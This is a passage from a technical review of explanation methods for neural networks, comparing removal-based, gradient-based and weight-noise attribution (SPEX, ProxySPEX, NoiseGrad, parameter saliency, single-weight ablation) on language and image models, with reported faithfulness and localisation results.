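Both papers measure faithfulness by how well the recovered function $\hat f$ predicts the model's outputs for random masks that were not used to build it:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_S \bigl(\hat f(S) - f(S)\bigr)^2}{\sum_S \bigl(f(S) - \bar f\bigr)^2}.$$

A perfect prediction scores 1, and always predicting the average output $\bar f$ scores 0. Kang and colleagues used DistilBERT for the reviews and a small Llama model for two sets of questions, HotpotQA and DROP. HotpotQA questions require facts from several articles, and DROP questions require steps such as counting or adding.

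| Test | SPEX | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | −1.09 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.43 | −5.29 |
| Film reviews, 256–511 words | 0.76 | 0.62 | −6.77 |

SPEX scores higher than LIME everywhere, but only modestly so on the longer question prompts. For prompts of 32 to 63 sentences, where it was still feasible to fit every pairwise interaction, a method that fits them all scored 0.59 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.57 for SPEX. The main benefit of SPEX is that it still runs when there are too many interactions to list.

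SHAP's Shapley values could be correct despite its negative scores. KernelSHAP gives most weight to masks that keep or remove very few passages, while the test masks keep about half. With 128 passages, a random mask hardly ever keeps more than 85. The test therefore suits SPEX, which also learns from masks that keep about half, but it provides little evidence about the effect of removing one or two passages from an otherwise complete prompt.

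ProxySPEX was 15% to 25% more faithful, on average, than LASSO, a linear fit similar to LIME but without the extra weight LIME gives to masks close to the original. Butler and colleagues also removed the passages or words that each method identified as most influential. With $8n\log_2 n$ masks, ProxySPEX found removals that changed the output more than LASSO's did on all four datasets, while SPEX beat LASSO only on the film reviews.

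In HotpotQA, people also labelled the sentences needed to answer each question. Kang and colleagues took each method's ten strongest interactions and calculated what share of their sentences had labels. SPEX recovered more labelled sentences than two methods that fit all interactions of up to three sentences. For one prompt of 128 sentences, SPEX's strongest three-way interaction consisted of the three labelled sentences. This match makes the explanation plausible, though a model could also reach the right answer from other sentences.

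Changing the prompt tests an explanation more directly. Kang and colleagues asked two models about a trolley that is heading away from five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a harmful interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which all appear in the familiar version of the puzzle. A small Llama model answered correctly 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the last sentence, which mentions that the reader hasn't stretched yet. Deleting that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, even though it is a reason not to pull the lever.

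### Gradients and removal on the same models

The SPEX paper compares SPEX with LIME, SHAP and other removal methods, and the ProxySPEX paper compares ProxySPEX with LASSO and SPEX. Neither comparison includes gradient methods, so evidence on how removal compares with gradients on language models has to come from tests of simpler methods.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) compares both families on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which are decoder-only models that generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Value Zeroing, the method closest to occlusion in the comparison, sets a token's internal representation to zero and reruns the model. ReAGent replaces tokens with alternatives from a second language model.

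They used a version of deletion that tracks how often the predicted class flips as the top words disappear, so higher scores are better. Insertion tracks the same flips as words return, so lower is better. Two softer tests keep or remove words at random, with probabilities that depend on their attributions, and higher is better for both. The results for Llama were:

| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Soft keeping | Soft removal | Seconds per review |
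|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 0.286 | 0.150 | 0.495 | 0.766 | 45.2 |
| ReAGent | 0.237 | 0.212 | 0.459 | 0.761 | 17.5 |
| Saliency map | 0.246 | 0.152 | 0.500 | 0.878 | 0.63 |
| Gradient times input | 0.265 | 0.144 | 0.504 | 0.878 | 0.63 |
| IG, 16 steps | 0.245 | 0.153 | 0.504 | 0.864 | 6.45 |
| Random scores | 0.231 | 0.213 | 0.427 | 0.779 | – |

Value Zeroing does best on deletion, the test it most resembles, but takes seven times as long as IG. Gradient times input is at least as good as IG in every column and ten times as fast, so IG's averaging of derivatives along a path did not help here, at least with 16 steps.

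The gradient methods' lead on soft removal comes entirely from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, where scores were several times higher than on the other datasets. Over the other four datasets, Value Zeroing averages 0.57, and the three gradient methods average 0.54 to 0.55. On Mistral, the soft-removal results for all of these methods barely differed from those for random scores.

The methods' ranking also depends on whether the model recomputes its attention weights after words are removed. When Huang and Chan kept the weights from the original prompt, Value Zeroing overtook the gradient methods on soft removal for Llama, scoring 0.532 against 0.523 for gradient times input and 0.511 for IG.

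An earlier version of the soft tests could rate random scores above IG because it used each attribution directly as the probability of keeping a word. Random scores kept 80 words of a film review on average, while IG's kept 18, and the random scores scored higher, at 0.132 to 0.089. Huang and Chan corrected this by rescaling the attributions so that every method keeps the same number of words on average.

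### Deleting words or replacing them

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested how much the evaluation of an explanation depends on how tokens are removed. For seven language models, they kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores and either deleted the others or replaced them with tokens from other examples. They compared the kept tokens with 50 random sets of the same size and counted how often the kept tokens preserved the prediction better. An uninformative explanation would do better about half the time.

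On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the attention weights of Llama-3.2 had a win rate of 86.4% under deletion but 42.6%, worse than chance, under replacement. On long film reviews, the same model's attention weights did better under replacement (91.8%) than under deletion (71.3%), probably because deleting four fifths of a long review leaves badly broken text. In five of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, changing the removal method moved the result for attention across the 55% threshold for positive evidence.

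Gradients did badly in many of these tests. Under deletion, 18 of 56 explanations lost to random tokens more often than they won, and 14 of the 18 were gradient explanations. Some ranked words such as "a" above "gorgeous". But gradients also had the best result under each method of removal. On the sentence-pair dataset, Llama-3.1's gradients beat random tokens 97.2% of the time under deletion and 90.1% under replacement.

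These results can support objections to both families. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that feature attribution often measures local sensitivity rather than the effect of a change that matters to people. The difference is large for text, because an editor can replace a word but can't change it by a tiny amount. The vectors along IG's path from a zero baseline to a word don't correspond to words either. Basu and Chakraborty object to removal because any intervention creates inputs the model was not trained on, which is also a problem when deleting parts of photographs.

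One response is to train the model on incomplete text. Madsen and colleagues built Steerling-8B, a language model trained to fill in masked tokens, so its training inputs already include them. This doesn't help with existing models trained without masking.

Another response is to consider every possible replacement. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, define the score of the token at position $i$ as

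$$A_i = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_{t} P(r \mid p_{i \to t})\,P(t \mid p_{-i})},$$

where $r$ is the model's response, $p$ the prompt, $p_{i \to t}$ the prompt with token $t$ at position $i$, and $p_{-i}$ the rest of the prompt. The denominator is the probability of the response averaged over all tokens in the vocabulary, weighted by how well each fits the context. The model's own probabilities supply the weights through Bayes' rule. This is the text version of drawing absent features to match the present ones, and it has the same side effect. A word that the rest of the prompt makes obvious scores near zero, even if the model uses it.

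In one test, a prompt included a text about a space probe, labeled "Passage", and asked for the probe's launch date. A small Llama model gave a muddled answer. The second half of the word "Passage" had a negative score, which means that replacing it with the model's likely alternatives made this answer more probable. One of these alternatives completed the word "Sentence". When Shilpika and colleagues changed the label to "Sentence", the model answered clearly.

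They compared the method with LIME, occlusion, gradient times input, ReAGent and GradientSHAP, which averages gradients between baselines and the input much as IG does. On several faithfulness metrics, their method usually beat the others or came close. However, the test covered only seven prompts and six models, all with fewer than two billion parameters, which is too little to rank LIME and occlusion against the gradient methods. Summing over the whole vocabulary at each position also takes a lot of computation.

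### Learning to predict the effect of removal

If users need explanations for many prompts, a small model can learn to predict the effect of removal. Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, did this for models that reason about images. A related method, AT2, uses attention to make similar predictions for text.

VSTREAM divides an image into regions and records how much attention each region receives from each part of the response. In a model with 32 layers and 36 attention heads per layer, this gives 1,152 numbers per region. VSTREAM multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results to predict how much the response's log-probability would fall if the model could not attend to that region. To learn the weights, it compares its predictions with the measured effects of 32 random masks on each of 2,000 examples.

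That takes 64,000 masked runs, about as many as ProxySPEX needs for 36 prompts of 128 passages each at its lowest setting. Training took about 4.5 hours on one GPU. Each new explanation then reuses attention weights the model has already computed, so it needs no extra forward or backward passes.

On Qwen3-VL-8B, VSTREAM scored 0.72 for how well its predicted effects matched measured ones, compared with 0.64 for the input gradient and 0.40 for plain attention weights. VSTREAM took 0.024 seconds per ten generated tokens, while the gradient took 2.8 seconds, 117 times as long. The comparison favours VSTREAM somewhat, because it was trained to predict this kind of removal. VSTREAM predicts the effect of removing several regions by adding up their separate scores, so it cannot represent the interactions that SPEX and ProxySPEX look for.

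## Adding noise to the weights: NoiseGrad

NoiseGrad multiplies a network's weights by random numbers close to 1 and averages the explanations of the resulting networks, whereas masking methods change only the network's input or internal activity. In the main tests, the explanations are saliency maps, so the method is parameter-based but not gradient-free. On images where the position of the evidence is known, NoiseGrad improved saliency maps about as much as SmoothGrad did, and combining the two helped slightly more.

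### Moving the boundary instead of the image

Bykov and colleagues noticed that the noise SmoothGrad adds to an image, usually 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, significantly lowers a network's accuracy. They suspected that besides smoothing out an erratic derivative, SmoothGrad might move some of the noisy copies near the decision boundary, where the output switches from one class to another and the derivatives are large. If that is why SmoothGrad works, changing the weights could also work, because it moves the boundary while the image stays the same.

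Let $\hat W$ be the trained weights and $E(x, W)$ the explanation that some base method gives for input $x$ and a network with weights $W$. NoiseGrad computes

$$E_{\text{NG}}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E\bigl(x,\ \hat W \odot \eta_i\bigr), \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(1, \sigma^2 I),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies each weight by its own random factor. FusionGrad also adds noise $\xi_j$ to the input and averages over both:

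$$E_{\text{FG}}(x) = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M} E\bigl(x + \xi_j,\ \hat W \odot \eta_i\bigr).$$

NoiseGrad can use any explanation method as its base. With occlusion, it would use no derivatives but would require 4,420 forward passes for 441 patch positions and ten noisy networks.

The noise also has a Bayesian motivation. Ordinary training returns one set of weights. Bayesian training returns a probability distribution over weights, the posterior, which favours those that fit the data well. A common shortcut, the Laplace approximation, puts a Gaussian around the trained weights:

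$$p(W \mid \text{data}) \approx \mathcal{N}(\hat W, H^{-1}).$$

$H$ contains the second derivatives of the loss, so the weights can vary most in directions where the loss hardly changes. For a network with a million weights, $H$ has $10^{12}$ entries, too many to compute. NoiseGrad instead gives each weight a standard deviation of $\sigma$ times its size. This is a crude substitute, because a large weight varies a lot even if the loss is very sensitive to it, and a weight of zero never changes. Still, when Bykov and colleagues compared NoiseGrad with two closer approximations of the posterior on a ResNet-18, the maps differed only slightly.

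### Why depth matters

In a linear model $f = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n$, multiplying either $w_i$ or $x_i$ by $\eta_i$ turns the $i$-th term into $w_i\eta_ix_i$. The same draw of multiplicative noise therefore has the same effect on the output whether it is applied to the weights or to the input. SmoothGrad adds its noise instead, so it also changes pixels with a value of 0. With noisy weights, the derivative with respect to $x_i$ is $w_i\eta_i$, which averages to $w_i$. NoiseGrad thus returns the ordinary saliency map for a linear model, and any improvement has to come from nonlinearity.

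The equivalence fails even with one hidden layer, because an input has a separate weight into each hidden unit. In the earlier network $\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1 - x_2)$, the two effects of $x_1$ cancel at $(1, 1)$. Multiplying $x_1$ by 1.1 raises both units by the same amount, so the output stays at 2. Noise on the weights differs between the units and breaks the cancellation. With $\sigma = 0.2$ on all the weights, the derivative with respect to $x_1$ still averages 0, but its standard deviation is 1.2, compared with an average derivative of 2 for $x_2$. After ten noisy networks, the score of $x_1$ is typically off by about 0.4. If the user takes absolute values before averaging, the errors can't cancel, and $x_1$ gets a score of about 1 although it has no local effect. SmoothGrad with the same amount of noise gives $x_1$ a score of almost exactly 0.

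More layers amplify the noise. In a chain of $L$ linear layers with one unit each, weight noise multiplies the output by $L$ random factors. Their product averages 1 and has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{(1+\sigma^2)^L - 1}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.2$, this is 0.2 for one layer, 0.69 for ten and 2.5 for fifty, whereas multiplying the input by a single random factor gives 0.2 at any depth. Wide layers average out some of the noise, so real networks are less affected than this chain, but a $\sigma$ that suits a shallow network may be too large for a deep one.

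Bykov and colleagues avoid a fixed value by choosing the $\sigma$ at which accuracy drops by about 5%, measured as

$$\mathrm{AD}(\sigma) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{ACC}(\sigma) - \mathrm{ACC}(\infty)}{\mathrm{ACC}(0) - \mathrm{ACC}(\infty)}.$$

$\mathrm{ACC}(\infty)$ is the accuracy of guessing. For a network with ten classes and an accuracy of 98.5%, the rule allows a fall to 94.1%. In tests on several architectures, the maps located the evidence best when accuracy fell by about as much as the rule allows, and less well when it fell further. The rule needs labelled images to measure accuracy, but only once per network.

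Adding noise to the weights does little to solve the saturation problem. In the network $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - w_1x_1 - w_2x_2)$ at $(1, 1)$, noise with $\sigma = 0.2$ on the two weights and on the bias inside the ReLU produces a nonzero derivative in about 2 of every 1,000 draws. This is ten times as often as with SmoothGrad, because the bias varies too, but the chance that at least one of ten noisy networks has a nonzero derivative is still only about 2%.

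### Digits on random photographs

To test the method, Bykov and colleagues placed handwritten digits on small photographs chosen at random. The background says nothing about the digit, so a good explanation should highlight the digit and its surroundings. They marked a square of 16 by 16 pixels around each digit in an image of 32 by 32. Localisation is the share of the 256 highest-scoring pixels that fall inside the square, which would be 0.25 for a random map. Faithfulness is a version of μFidelity that blackens 32 random pixels at a time. The averages over 256 images for a ResNet-9, with saliency as the base method, were:

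| Method | Forward and backward passes with 10 samples per kind of noise | Localisation | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 1 of each | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| SmoothGrad | 10 of each | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| NoiseGrad | 10 of each | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| FusionGrad | 100 of each | 0.84 | 0.37 |

Either kind of noise clearly helps localisation, and the choice between them makes little difference. FusionGrad needs ten times as many passes as NoiseGrad to gain another 0.01.

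The differences in faithfulness are small compared with the variation between images, which has a standard deviation of about 0.15. With 256 images, each average has a standard error of about 0.01, as large as the differences between neighbouring rows. All the methods were applied to the same images, so a paired comparison can detect smaller differences, but the order of SmoothGrad and NoiseGrad is uncertain. The first version of the paper measured faithfulness on 50 images with a rank correlation, and there SmoothGrad scored higher than NoiseGrad, 0.27 to 0.25.

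Of the properties measured, robustness improved most with NoiseGrad. Bykov and colleagues measured it as the largest change in the map across ten slightly altered copies of the image, so lower scores are better. With IG as the base method, NoiseGrad reduced the score from 0.056 to 0.017, while SmoothGrad gave 0.059. As with the stability scores on ImageNet, the scale of the maps may affect these results because the formula does not correct for it. NoiseGrad also raised IG's localisation score from 0.64 to 0.69.

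The first version of the paper also compared five architectures by AUROC, which here measures how well an explanation ranks pixels inside the marked area above those outside it. NoiseGrad scored higher than SmoothGrad by 0.008 on ResNet-9, 0.015 on ResNet-18 and 0.026 on ResNet-50, so weight noise may be more useful in deeper networks. On all three, NoiseGrad alone did better than the combination of the two methods.

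On 250 ImageNet photographs, FusionGrad had the clearest advantage. Its localisation was 0.75, against 0.69 for SmoothGrad, 0.68 for NoiseGrad and 0.55 for the saliency map. Faithfulness was between 0.02 and 0.04 for all four, which is close to no correlation. If the test again blackened only 32 pixels, it changed less than a thousandth of the image, which would hardly have affected the output.

Zhou, Ma and colleagues tested the methods independently on ImageNet photographs with three other networks in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024). Localisation scores were 0.64 for the plain gradient, 0.69 for NoiseGrad, 0.70 for SmoothGrad and 0.71 for FusionGrad. On two other metrics, NoiseGrad scored almost the same as the plain gradient. The amount of noise may explain this, since Zhou and colleagues recommend keeping 90% to 95% of the weight noise within 0.01 of its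 centre, or a standard deviation of about 0.005, whereas Bykov and colleagues used 0.2 on ImageNet.

NoiseGrad takes longer to run than you would expect from the number of passes. It draws a random number for each weight, whereas SmoothGrad draws one for each input feature, and there are usually far more weights than input features. On a GPU with 100 samples and a ResNet-18, NoiseGrad took about 7.5 times as long as SmoothGrad when the base method was a saliency map. With IG it took only twice as long, because each explanation takes longer to compute, so the noise accounts for less of the total time.

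### Which network does the average describe?

NoiseGrad computes each map in its average from a noisy copy of the network, not from the network in use. Zhou and colleagues point out that a smoothed gradient is not guaranteed to represent the original faithfully. A user who asks why a deployed classifier rejected an image may therefore get an explanation of a group of similar classifiers instead.

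Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, offer a partial reply. They build on *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020), which explained Bayesian networks by sampling weights, and prove that the average map is itself the map of a definite function. Let $\bar f(x) = \mathbb{E}_W[f(x, W)]$ be the average output over the sampled networks. Differentiation and averaging can change places, so

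$$\nabla \bar f(x) = \mathbb{E}_W\bigl[\nabla f(x, W)\bigr].$$

The same holds for IG, because it is linear in the network function. With enough samples, NoiseGrad therefore gives the saliency map or IG scores of $\bar f$. The averaged IG scores add up to $\bar f(x) - \bar f(x')$, so they are complete for the average network but generally not for the original.

The identity holds only if the scores keep their signs until they are averaged. Sarpong and Commey note that when SmoothGrad takes absolute values before averaging, the result is not the gradient of any smoothed model, and the same reasoning applies to NoiseGrad. Bykov and colleagues used absolute values in their tests, which is compatible with the theorem only if they took them after averaging.

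If a system makes its predictions by averaging over sampled networks, $\bar f$ is the deployed model and the objection doesn't apply. For an ordinary network, the objection is stronger the more $\bar f$ differs from $f$. In the two-input network at $(0.2, 1)$, the second hidden unit is off, but noise with $\sigma = 0.2$ switches it on in about 4% of draws. The output is 1.6 for $f$ and 1.596 for $\bar f$, while the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is 3 for $f$ and 2.84 for $\bar f$. Users can compare the outputs without extra computation because the forward passes already produce them, but similar outputs don't guarantee similar derivatives.

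Averaging can also hide that the sampled networks rely on different evidence. Bykov, Höhne and colleagues grouped the maps that a Bayesian network produced for one picture of trousers and found seven clusters, each highlighting a different pattern. They propose taking a percentile of the sampled scores at each pixel instead of the average. The 5th percentile, which they call the intersection, is high only where nearly all the networks give a high score, while the 95th, which they call the union, is high wherever at least a few do. In photographs of horses, a watermark in the corner kept a high score even at the 5th percentile, so the classifier's reliance on it did not depend on one particular set of weights.

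They tested these maps on the digits with random backgrounds, using 100 sampled maps per image and layer-wise relevance propagation as the base method. The AUROC here compares digit pixels with background pixels, and the last column is the share of positive attribution that falls on the digit. For networks sampled with dropout, which randomly switches off units, the results were:

| Map | AUROC | Share on the digit |
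|---|---|---|
| Single network with average weights | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Average of the maps | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| Intersection | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| Union | 0.86 | 0.87 |

Averaging did not improve on the single network here. The maps were probably informative despite an AUROC near 0.5, since over 90% of the positive attribution was on the digit. The AUROC could be this low because the digit contains both the most positive and the most negative scores, which would put its pixels at both ends of the ranking and the background in the middle. That would also explain why the union did well. Scores that vary a lot between networks have a high 95th percentile and a low 5th percentile, so the union may be finding pixels whose scores vary, much as VarGrad does with noisy images.

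On microscope images of lung tissue, where experts had marked the cancer cells, the average scored 0.66, slightly better than the single network's 0.65. The 99th percentile scored 0.72. The standard deviation across images was 0.17 for all three.

### Averaging over separately trained networks

NoiseGrad stays close to one trained network, so it can't show how the explanation would differ if training had started from other random weights. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (2023), measured this by training 30 networks of each kind and explaining the same images with all of them. Their signal-to-noise ratio divides the size of the average map, $\mu$, by the total standard deviation, $s$, of the maps around it:

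$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert s\rVert}.$$

Below 1, the differences between networks are larger than what they have in common. For ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes, the ratios were:

| Method | Uses gradients | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Depends on the version | 0.39 |
| Input gradient | Yes | 0.59 |
| SmoothGrad applied to IG | Yes | 0.68 |
| IG | Yes | 0.70 |
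| LIME | No | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, last layers | Yes | 2.36 |

The networks all had validation accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%, yet for a picture of a golf ball, the gradients of some networks highlighted an area that barely overlapped with the average map. The SmoothGrad result shows that adding noise to the input does not solve this. In another experiment, giving all the networks the same starting weights raised the ratio for the gradient only from 0.69 to 0.83, so the random order of the training images also matters. Woerl and colleagues found that in smaller networks the ratio fell with depth, rose with width and dropped sharply when they added ReLU or max-pooling.

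A method with a low ratio can still be faithful. The differences may be real, as with the networks trained on the bus survey, and Woerl and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for SHAP's low score. Some of the variation may instead come from the explainer, since LIME and many versions of SHAP sample at random. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) separates the two sources by retraining the model with the explainer's settings fixed, then keeping the model fixed and varying the explainer's random draws. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) avoids random draws in the explainer by using layer-wise relevance propagation. It fine-tunes 200 language models per setting, keeps those with similar accuracy, and compares explanations only on texts that they all label the same way.

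Averaging maps over $n$ networks raises the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of $\sqrt n$. With 30 networks the factor is 5.5, which raises even SHAP's ratio from 0.39 to about 2.1. This requires 30 training runs, while NoiseGrad requires no extra training.

The two kinds of average also suit different purposes. Woerl and colleagues use the classifier only as a tool to learn about the phenomenon behind the data, such as which features of a tissue sample predict whether a treatment will work. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proposes a similar method, DASH, which averages absolute SHAP values over independently trained models. DASH gives up completeness to get a stable ranking and leaves the deployed model unchanged.

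If two features are always equal in the data, training may produce $f = x_1$ half the time and $f = x_2$ the other half. Averaging the explanations of many such networks then splits the credit equally, as SHAP with matching draws does, even if the deployed network uses only $x_1$. NoiseGrad would give $x_2$ no credit in that network, because multiplying a weight of zero by noise leaves it at zero.

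## Finding the weights behind one output: parameter saliency and weight ablation

NoiseGrad disturbs every weight in a network but produces a heatmap over the input. Other methods score the weights themselves, either from derivatives or by removing weights, so they explain a misclassified image with a list of filters. Switching off the 30 or so filters with the highest derivative-based scores corrected 12% of an image classifier's mistakes. In 12% to 31% of cases, removing a single weight from small language models trained to have few nonzero weights led to a short rule for when that weight matters.

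### Parameter saliency

In parameter saliency, which uses gradients, the score that Levin and colleagues give filter $k$ for an image $x$ with correct label $y$ is

$$s_k(x, y) = \frac{1}{|\alpha_k|}\sum_{i \in \alpha_k}\left|\frac{\partial L(x, y)}{\partial W_i}\right|,$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the set of weights in the filter. The loss $L$ depends on the correct label, so the method can only explain mistakes on labelled images. The image must also come from outside the training set, because training brings the derivatives on its own images close to zero.

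The raw scores are a poor guide to one particular mistake. In ResNet-50, filters in early layers score higher on average than filters in later ones. Levin and colleagues suggest three reasons: early filters respond to edges and textures, which most photographs contain; early layers have fewer filters, so each one has more influence; and the effects of early filters build up on the way through the network. A ranking by raw score would therefore tend to return the same early filters for every image. To find the filters that are unusually sensitive for this image, they subtract each filter's average score over the validation set, $\mu_k$, and divide by its standard deviation, $\sigma_k$:

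$$\hat s_k(x, y) = \frac{s_k(x, y) - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

Suppose an early filter scores 11 on an image, and its usual score is 10 with a standard deviation of 2. Its standardised score is 0.5. A late filter scores 1, and its usual score is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so its standardised score is 5. The late filter ranks first by standardised score, although its derivatives are eleven times smaller.

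Misclassified images have higher standardised scores on average than correctly classified ones, and Levin and colleagues take this as evidence that salient filters are malfunctioning. The loss gives a simpler explanation. The usual classification loss is $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class, and all its derivatives shrink towards zero as $p_y$ approaches 1. An image that the network classifies correctly and confidently therefore scores below average on almost every filter, and a confident mistake tends to score above average, whichever filters are at fault. This probably also explains much of why, when Levin and colleagues compared images by the cosine similarity of their scores, 89.0% of the ten nearest neighbours of correctly classified images were also correctly classified, compared with 10.8% for misclassified images.

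Seeing which mistakes lie close together is more informative. ResNet-50 mistook one Great Pyrenees for a kuvasz, another large white dog, and the nearest neighbours of that image were ones where the network had made the same mistake or its reverse. Another group contained beagles and basset hounds mistaken for each other. Leg length is a major difference between the two breeds, and these photographs either showed the dog from a high angle or left out its legs. When Levin and colleagues searched with the activations of a late layer instead, the neighbours looked more alike, but the network had classified most of them correctly.

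### Changing the salient filters

To test the ranking, Levin and colleagues set filters to zero, together with the biases of the normalisation step that follows them. They did this for every ImageNet validation image that ResNet-50 misclassified:

| Filters set to zero | Effect on confidence in the wrong class |
|---|---|
| 100 most salient | Falls by up to 30% |
| 100 random | Falls by about 7% |
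| 100 least salient | No effect |

Removing about 20 salient filters raised confidence in the correct class the most. Removing about 30, roughly 0.1% of the network's filters, corrected the largest share of images, 12%. The share fell as more were removed, because some salient filters are also needed for a correct answer. Adding a little random noise to the filters instead of removing them gave similar trends.

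The random-filter control shows that the salient filters matter to the prediction, but I would expect the same result from filters that are merely influential.

Removing salient filters also lowered the network's confidence on images it had classified correctly. Some of the corrections may therefore not involve a faulty filter, because lowering confidence in a wrong class can make the second-ranked class the new prediction, and that class is often the right one.

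In a second test, Levin and colleagues updated the chosen filters instead of removing them, using one step of gradient descent on a single misclassified image. Updating the 150 most salient filters, about 0.6% of the total, corrected as many of these images as updating the whole network. It also helped the image's ten nearest neighbours, which came from a separate collection of photographs and played no part in the update. Updating random filters or the least salient filters helped the neighbours less, even though Levin and colleagues had rescaled the gradients to the same size. This is better evidence that similar mistakes involve the same filters. The updates also introduced new errors, so the method is useful for diagnosing mistakes but not yet for repairing a network.

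### From filters back to pixels

A list of filters means little to most people, so Levin and colleagues also trace it back to the image. They choose the ten most salient filters, multiply their scores by 100, and leave the other scores alone. This gives a target $\hat s'$ in which the ten filters dominate. The heatmap is

$$M = \bigl|\nabla_x D\bigl(\hat s(x, y), \hat s'\bigr)\bigr|,$$

where $D$ is the cosine distance, which depends on the relative sizes of the scores. A high value marks a pixel where a small change would make the ten filters more or less prominent. The scores already consist of derivatives with respect to the weights, so this map differentiates twice, once by weight and once by pixel. It takes seconds per image.

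In one example, ResNet-50 classified a great white shark as a killer whale. The map highlighted a seal and a boat elsewhere in the picture. Hiding the seal alone did not correct the prediction, which suggests that the network had not simply mistaken the seal for the whale. Hiding the most highlighted areas did correct it, and also hiding less highlighted areas raised confidence in the right class further. By then the saliency of the ten filters had fallen by 80%. Levin and colleagues also pasted the seal and boat into 40 other shark photographs, and the probability of "killer whale" rose in 39 of them, by 3.75% on average. Killer whale pictures in ImageNet often include man-made structures that resemble the boat, so the network may have learned to associate the seal and boat together with the label. Grad-CAM, applied to the predicted label, put much less emphasis on the boat and the sky.

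They repeated the masking on many misclassified images, always leaving the labelled object visible. Hiding the highlighted pixels raised confidence in the right class and lowered it in the wrong one (both $p < 0.05$). Hiding the same number of random pixels had no significant effect on either ($p = 0.854$ and $0.695$).

### One weight at a time in a language model

A single weight is harder to explain than a filter because, in an ordinary network, it may take part in many unrelated computations. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained on Python code with most of their weights set to zero, which should make the remaining weights easier to understand. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) tests whether it does by measuring each weight's effect without gradients.

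The researchers set one weight to zero and ran the model on a large sample of text. At every position, the model gives each possible next token $t$ a probability, $p(t)$ with the weight in place and $q(t)$ without it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two predictions are:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the predictions are identical. If $p$ gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, shifting them to 0.8 and 0.2 gives a divergence of 0.037, and shifting them to 0.5 and 0.5 gives 0.37.

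The positions with the largest divergences show where the weight matters. The procedure turns them into a rule and tests it:

1. Keep the positions that account for the top 90% of the total divergence.
2. Show them to a large language model, which proposes up to 100 short rules written as Python functions, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*".
3. For each rule, switch the weight off everywhere except where the rule applies, and measure how much of the lost performance returns.
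4. Do the reverse, with the weight on only where the rule does not apply.

If $L_{\text{on}}$ is the average loss with the weight in place, $L_{\text{off}}$ the loss without it, and $L_{\text{rule}}$ the loss in step 3, then

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{L_{\text{off}} - L_{\text{rule}}}{L_{\text{off}} - L_{\text{on}}}.$$

A rule passes if it recovers at least 75% of the effect, its opposite recovers at most 25%, and it applies to no more than half of the positions. A rule that picked half of the positions at random would fail, because it and its opposite would each recover about 50%. For one weight in the Python model, the *import* or *from* rule recovered 100% and its opposite 0%, though the weight's total effect on the average loss was only 0.0004.

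The tests covered two sparse models and two ordinary, dense ones. These are the shares of weights with a rule that passed on text not used to write it:

| Test | Sparse models | Dense models |
|---|---|---|
| One sample of new text | 17–35% | 5–9% |
| Stricter test over repeated samples | 12–31% | Near zero |

The second row comes from a revised version of the study, which scored every weight on ten separate samples. In the sparse models, 85% to 90% of the variation in scores reflected differences between weights that persisted across samples. In Pythia-70m, one of the dense models, only 47% did, so about half of the variation depended on which text was sampled.

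Using a different language model to write the rules changed the percentages by up to 30 percentage points, although the sparse models always stayed ahead. The scores also depend on how much context a rule can use. For example, one weight helps the Python model decide whether a quotation mark closes a string, which requires looking at earlier text. The best rule restricted to the current token scored −0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and a rule that could look back up to eight tokens scored 0.83.

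Rules for single weights can reveal detail that a unit's activity doesn't show. For example, one unit in the Python model responds mostly to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Different weights matter for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. Such a rule describes when a weight matters but doesn't explain what the weight computes.

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results of the 2025 work but presents evidence that the small circuits extracted from sparse models do not match the models' true computations. Testing one weight at a time avoids part of this problem because the rest of the model stays intact.

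### The cost for a network of P weights

As with input features, the number of passes grows with the number of weights for removal but not for derivatives:

| Method | Passes for $P$ weights and one input |
|---|---|
| Derivatives | 1 forward and 1 backward |
| Removing each weight in turn | $P + 1$ forward |

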